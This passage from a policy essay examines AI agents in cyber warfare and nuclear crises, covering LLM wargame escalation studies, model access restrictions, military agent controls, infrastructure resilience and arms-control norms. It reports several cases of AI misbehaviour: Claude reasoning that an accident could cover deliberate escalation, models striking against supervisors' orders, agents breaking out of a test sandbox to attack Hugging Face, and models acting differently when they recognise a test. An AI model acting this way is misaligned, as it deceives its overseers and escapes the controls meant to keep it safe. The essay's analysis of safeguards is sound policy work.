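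In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side reached the level Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

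Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them, according to the main text, though a table in the appendix gives 14 percent.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games. It was cautious and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but when there was one, it crossed the nuclear threshold every time and won 75 percent of its games. The games with deadlines also described more desperate situations, which may explain some of the change.

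Payne also added accidents that made a move more aggressive than the one the model had chosen, and told only that model about them. In one case, Claude reasoned that it could use its accident as cover for a deliberate escalation. A government could make the same calculation when an agent exceeds its orders, which gives the victim another reason to doubt the excuse.

### What the simulation can and can't support

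The rules encouraged the models to escalate. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and the gravest nuclear threats counted in full only after one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. In one scenario, the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A model that treated the simulation as a game to win would have escalated whatever its attitude to real nuclear war.

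The accidents also favored escalation, since they could only make a move more aggressive. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique published online, counts 46 accidents and points out that they caused two of the three full nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move, and the game ended before it could react. The 95 percent figure may also be slightly too high, because two of the options above the threshold are threats rather than strikes.

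Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through war games, object to using the results to predict how people would behave. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that games between language models provide evidence only about language models. They aren't surprised that the models escalated, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and even if it's correct, it doesn't make the models any safer as advisers.

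Twenty-one games is also a small sample, as Payne acknowledges, and newer models have since replaced all three that he tested. But earlier experiments had similar results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises one in which every model tested tended to escalate, and another in which some of the 12 models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

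No one seems to have published a repeat of Payne's tournament, but a much larger test followed in August 2026. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about crises, each model had to recommend one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

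The two studies disagree less than it appears, because the 95 percent is a share of games and the 2 percent is a share of single answers. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn, so each game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of nuclear use, 96 percent of games would include nuclear use. Even with a 2 percent chance per choice, 47 percent of games would. The models in Payne's games still seem to have been more willing to use nuclear weapons, probably because of the rules and the scenarios.

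People don't clearly do better. In the second scenario of Schneider and colleagues' war game, 9 percent of human teams used nuclear weapons in a single decision. The scenarios are too different for a fair comparison, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their results.

More worryingly, they found that the models' answers were inconsistent. They asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would see one confident recommendation and wouldn't know that the model might recommend the opposite if asked again.

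The advice also depended on which country was asking. Averaged over all the models, 31 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the country was North Korea, compared with 10 percent when it was the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. But if an American analyst used a model to predict North Korea's next move, the same tendency could make an attack look more likely than it was.

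Keay's simulations were less alarming than Payne's. He supplied an AI model with military doctrine, historical cases and realistic scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and ran the scenarios hundreds of times. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional war, and that use usually stayed limited. This is somewhat reassuring about all-out war, but the model still treated nuclear weapons as a way to avoid defeat.

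None of these three studies tested the models that solved Zero Energy, which may behave better or worse. Jensen and colleagues also didn't test deadlines. They found that adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points, a far smaller change than GPT-5.2 showed under Payne's deadlines. A government that tested an AI adviser only on questions without a time limit could badly misjudge what the adviser would recommend ten minutes before a missile was due to land.

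## What could limit the damage

An AI adviser can mislead a president about a missile attack only after something earlier has gone wrong, such as an intrusion into a warning network. Most protective measures address those earlier failures. None is dependable alone, but combining several can offer more protection. If four independent measures each stopped half of the attacks that reached them, about 6 percent would get past all four (0.5⁴). More would get through if one flaw defeated several measures at once, for example if the same stolen password opened both the office network and the backups.

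### Restricting access to capable models

AI companies can make attacks rarer by controlling who gets their best models. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software. Those organisations could then look for flaws before most attackers had a similar tool.

That head start lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A software company can fix many flaws in two months, but a waterworks may have to wait longer than that for a planned shutdown to install fixes. Mythos may not have been used only for defense, either, as Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* (August 2026) cites reports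 that Anthropic was helping the NSA use it for offensive operations.

Governments can also restrict access to AI models. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe a US export-control order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer. A successor, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by November. Such an order works quickly, but a foreign hospital that relied on the model for cyber defence would suddenly lose it.

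The Chinese company Moonshot tried a different method with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

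Removing knowledge of cyberattacks from a model should last longer than teaching it to refuse, because users can train away refusals fairly easily. But users can also train the knowledge back in, or let the agent look it up during an attack. Removal also takes those skills away from defenders who use the model to test their own networks. Moonshot released its model's weights in November, so it can't withdraw the model if somebody misuses it.

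Open-weight models are four to six months behind the best ones, so restricting a new model delays wider access to similar capabilities by roughly that long, provided nobody steals it. Dubber and Lazar warn that a thief could rebuild a military cyber agent from the model's weights alone. They want governments to keep such agents away from proxy groups, and researchers to consider the risks before publishing the most capable tools. Both precautions take few resources, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to build defences.

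### Limits on military agents

Armed forces will use AI agents whatever AI companies prefer. In June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Limits on American military agents will therefore have to come mainly from the government's own rules.

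The main US rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Pentagon summary, a weapon must also have proved reliable under realistic conditions. But the directive does not apply to autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so it covers a drone that bombs a generator but not an AI agent that wrecks the same generator by computer. Other rules govern cyber operations.

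The government could close this gap soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In late July the update was still pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the new version cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. The paper is about drones and the software that directs them, but its definition, read literally, would include some cyber agents.

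Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* proposes that high-risk offensive operations by the most autonomous agents require a senior official's approval, based on a written risk assessment. This would prevent an automatic counter-attack on an innocent hospital if the official takes the time to check. An officer who has to approve 200 steps in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each and will probably start approving everything. If only destructive steps need approval, and there are five, the officer has more than an hour and a half for each.

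**Limits on where and how long an agent may act.** An agent's traffic could pass through a gateway that allows only listed addresses, and its passwords could expire after 24 hours unless someone renewed them. These controls belong outside the agent, because software built to defeat an enemy's security may also defeat its operator's. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. If an enemy cuts the connection, however, the passwords can't be renewed and the agent stops halfway through its work. A cyber dead hand, which is meant to act after contact is lost, couldn't use expiring passwords.

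A military could test an agent repeatedly before using it. If the agent stays within its limits in all of *n* independent test runs, its true rate of straying is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that it strays less than once in 1,000 operations would therefore take about 3,000 clean runs. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $504,000, which is very little for a military. But the results may not hold in real operations, because an enemy's network will differ from the cyber range and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The military would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

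The August article in Just Security also proposes shutdown controls, tamper-proof logs and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. Good logs would at least let a government find out what its agent had done before telling an adversary that it was an accident.

### The US cyber strategy and the case against waiting

American policy is moving towards using agents more widely. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, released on 6 March 2026, says the government will adopt agentic AI, AI that acts on its own, to "securely scale network defense and disruption". The same passage, quoted by Cyber Daily, says American cyber diplomacy will make AI serve "global stability". Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026) describes a more aggressive approach to deterrence and greater reliance on private companies.

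The seven-page strategy does not specify what "securely" requires. Five days after its release, Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that the promised action plan did not appear to have been published with the strategy. It also asked how the government would vet companies that disrupt foreign networks, who would approve their targets and who would be liable for mistakes.

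According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum in August ordered a programme in which private companies, under federal control, conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. It forbids operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as an armed attack. But if intelligence agencies can't clearly show that a group is tied to a foreign government, companies may treat it as criminal. The memorandum doesn't exclude AI agents, so an agent could attack a group that turns out to work for Russia or China, a mistake that a slow investigation might have caught.

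Supporters of faster adoption argue that a military that waits for people to decide will lose to one that doesn't. CSIS says of autonomous weapons that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," because Russia is already using them in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. The same argument could apply to cyber agents. But CSIS recommends experimenting now on American training grounds, with careful evaluation, which is compatible with keeping people in charge of destructive decisions.

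Speed also matters much more for containing an attack than for retaliating. A company may lose its servers if it takes an extra hour to disconnect an intruder, but a government usually loses little by waiting an hour or even a week to retaliate, since a counter-attack doesn't repair anything. The decision is harder when a foreign server is directing an attack still in progress. Officials could approve a narrow response in advance, such as blocking the server's traffic, so that agents can contain the attack within minutes. Officials would still decide whether to destroy the server, since that could start a war.

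### Keeping infrastructure running

If an attack gets through, utilities can still stop it from spreading, breaking equipment or lasting for months. Most of the measures are old, and some need no AI.

**Separated networks** limit where an intruder can go. Dubber and Lazar want strict controls between parts of a network, so that an intruder who reaches a water controller can't go on to the power supply. A utility can also install a one-way gateway, hardware that lets readings out of the control system but no commands in. Separation slows worms too. If it halves the number of machines each copy can reach, and so the rate of new infections, a reproduction number of 1.5 falls to 0.75 and the worm dies out. But staff and suppliers lose convenient remote access, and some will create unofficial ways around the barrier. An attacker can also bring the code in by hand, as Stuxnet's makers probably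 did.

**Manual operation** has the best evidence behind it, because it ended the Ukrainian blackouts and kept Plymouth's water running. It is expensive over long periods. Keeping one person at a substation day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If Harrow Valley has 60 substations, it would need 252 trained people, or 42 to cover only the ten most important. The company could train office staff and recent retirees, but it would have to hold regular drills and keep the hand-operated switches when it buys new equipment.

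**Offline backups** preserve data when an attacker wipes the originals and any connected copies. Maersk nearly lost its directory of users and computers in the 2017 NotPetya attack because all the copies were connected to one another. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine before the worm arrived. A disconnected copy costs little, but it is always somewhat out of date, and staff have to practise restoring it. For a PLC, the backup has to include the instructions engineers loaded into it. Dubber and Lazar also want paper copies of critical records and ways to signal without a network.

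**Spare equipment** shortens the longest outages. In the earlier example, twenty utilities shared 12 spare transformers and ended up 18 short. At roughly $5 million each, 18 more would cost $90 million, or $4.5 million per utility. For Harrow Valley, that is a one-time cost of $9 per home. But the utilities would have to order the transformers more than two years before an attack, and many designs fit only a few sites. The spares might also sit unused for decades, which makes them hard to justify to the regulators who approve electricity prices.

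### Why these measures remain undone

Dubber and Lazar blame cost, complexity and misplaced confidence in existing digital protection. Cost is a greater obstacle because a utility pays for protection while its customers receive most of the benefit.

Suppose a measure costs Harrow Valley $2 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a week-long blackout from 2 to 1 percent. Such a blackout would cost the company $40 million and its customers $500 million. The measure saves the company an average of only $0.4 million a year, so the company has a financial reason not to buy it. The region as a whole would still gain, because customers save an average of another $5 million a year.

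Governments can correct this with rules or money, but both meet resistance. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states sued, water associations joined them, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. The Trump administration's 2026 cyber strategy lists energy, water and healthcare among its priorities, but its goals also include streamlining cybersecurity regulation. EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* notes that the strategy creates no immediate compliance requirements, though an accompanying order expands support for state and local governments.

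Small utilities need people as well as software. *When AI Runs the Operations* argues that public money matters most for them, because companies have little reason to build tools for customers who can't pay much. It suggests tools that list what is on a network and show which flaws to fix first. Badly chosen help can make things worse. The volunteers who maintain cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had to stop paying for reports of security flaws because poor AI-generated ones overwhelmed them.

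A national programme to send engineers to water systems would be affordable. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If one engineer could inspect 25 a year, take exposed controllers off the internet and set up offline backups, visiting every system once would take 2,000 engineer-years. At $150,000 per engineer-year, that would cost $300 million. The number of visits per engineer is a guess, and finding 2,000 qualified people may be harder than finding the money. Still, much of the work would be simple, since the attackers in Minnesota got into many systems through the same two internet ports.

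### Protecting nuclear forces

A government can make its nuclear command networks harder to attack by spreading them over many sites and separating them from conventional networks. Schneider notes that this is less efficient and more expensive. A satellite reserved for nuclear warning can't help missile-defence crews in a conventional war, so the country needs another satellite for them.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes the cheaper option of keeping a few hubs and defending them better. But nobody can prove that the defence will hold, so leaders may still doubt their ability to retaliate. The United States currently combines both approaches, with more separate satellites but shared data centres. Schneider also recommends keeping manual procedures, for the same reason that a power company should.

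States could also pledge not to use agents against each other's NC3, as *When AI Runs the Operations* recommends, though this is still only a proposal. They would give up an option they should rarely want to use, and military lawyers would have a reason to refuse risky operations. But states would have to agree on what the pledge covers. A country that listed its entangled systems would be giving its enemy a target list, but if it kept the list secret, it couldn't expect an enemy's agent to avoid them. A pledge limited to obvious systems, such as early-warning satellites and their ground stations, would be easier to keep.

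**Hotlines** help after a mistake. A 1971 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement fits the case of a stray agent well and has no end date, but it doesn't cover China. Hotlines also work only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

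Other channels have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) mentions CATALINK, a concept for a more resilient crisis communication link, as one possible improvement. A link that survives a cyberattack would be useful because the ordinary ones might fail when leaders most need to explain what their agents had done.

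**Human control of nuclear use** has advanced mostly through diplomatic statements. In a 2022 policy review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

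Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he "wouldn't call it an agreement". The two governments put the same sentence in their summaries of a meeting. That statement includes no way to check compliance, and each country keeps its military use of AI secret. Vaddi says people outside government are still discussing how to turn such statements into something real.

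The US–Chinese statement also covers only the final decision to launch. It would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but not an AI system that gives a president a false warning, or an agent that breaks into the warning network. The American promise of 2022 is wider because it includes actions that inform the decision. Chris McGuire, another former official, told ChinaTalk that banning AI from nuclear command altogether would be a mistake because AI could greatly improve early warning.

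The Federation of American Scientists' report, based on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, suggests that governments set clear limits on AI in launch-related functions, require special testing for other nuclear uses, and start with safer uses such as maintenance and finding software flaws. One participant argued that slow human channels can prevent escalation by giving diplomats time to talk. AI that processes a warning in seconds could preserve that time if leaders use the minutes saved to check the warning rather than to launch sooner.

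### Existing rules between states

Rules could discourage attacks on infrastructure even where defences are poor. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. Two of these are that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, and that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

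On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on its members to follow the UN's cyber norms. Russian hackers cut the power in western Ukraine the same day. The norms have no enforcement mechanism, and later attacks suggest that they restrain governments only weakly. In July 2025, UN members agreed to create a permanent forum for talks on cybersecurity, where governments can discuss autonomous agents.

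The word "intentionally" is a problem when an agent causes the damage, because a government whose agent strayed into a hospital's network could say that it never intended any. *When AI Runs the Operations* recommends that states affirm that the existing norms apply equally to autonomous agents. States could go further and treat releasing an agent without adequate limits as a breach in itself. That would make carelessness harder to excuse, but a victim would still have to show who released the agent.

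During a war, the law of armed conflict applies as well. It binds people and states, so a commander can't pass responsibility to an agent. Three of its basic rules are that attackers must:

- aim only at military targets;
- refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage;
- take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

Hospitals have special protection, and the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions adds protection for drinking-water installations and nuclear power stations. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of its rules.

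These rules are hard to apply to agents. A commander has to estimate civilian harm before an attack, but an agent may choose its route and methods after the estimate is made. The more freedom the agent has, the less reliable the estimate is, which is a legal reason for the limits on targets and time described above. States also disagree about whether disabling a computer without breaking anything counts as an "attack", so some of the rules may not cover an agent that switches off a city's phones without damaging them. A power grid that supplies an army base can be a lawful target, even if it also supplies a hospital.

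### The dispute over a ban

Since existing rules leave these gaps, some researchers want a new agreement. Dubber and Lazar expect a ban to fail, partly because nobody could verify it. Inspectors can't search every server in a country for an agent the way they can count missile silos. They add that a ban would not affect rogue states and criminals, the actors most willing to take risks. Dubber and Lazar prefer to limit the spread of agents and invest in defence.

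Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon argue in *Foreign Affairs* that governments should establish international norms alongside technical defences, according to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*. Lara Translate's *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, a summary of their article, describes a proposed US–Chinese agreement to ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, along with rules for reporting major incidents and shared tools for managing crises. Power, water, hospitals and nuclear sites would be the obvious targets to protect first.

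The two sides disagree less than it seems. Kraprayoon also co-wrote *When AI Runs the Operations*, which says that a blanket prohibition is unlikely to succeed because states want these agents too much. Nobody knows how to carry out the inspections that a ban on having agents would require. Banning their use against particular targets, such as waterworks, would not require inspections because victims could report attacks. Investigators would still have to identify the attacker. They would also have to show that an agent acted without a person's approval, which may be impossible from the victim's logs. Banning all attacks on those targets, whether by people or agents, would be simpler because investigators wouldn't have to show this.

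Such an agreement would be valuable even though criminals would ignore it, as its critics say, because it would bind two of the governments most able to prepare attacks on dozens of utilities at once. It would also give both governments a clearer duty to act against criminals on their own territory.

A 2015 agreement between the United States and China offers some evidence of how long such a promise might last. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The following year, the security company FireEye reported a marked fall in Chinese intrusions, though the fall had begun before the agreement and probably had several causes. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement, which did not include inspections, may therefore have helped for a while, but a utility would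 be unwise to delay its own protection because of a similar one.

Preparation for an attack may be the hardest thing to restrict. In February 2024, US agencies said a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations to be able to disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied involvement. A ban on attacks would not apply to this kind of access until someone used it. Banning the access as well would require both countries to give up something they don't admit to having.
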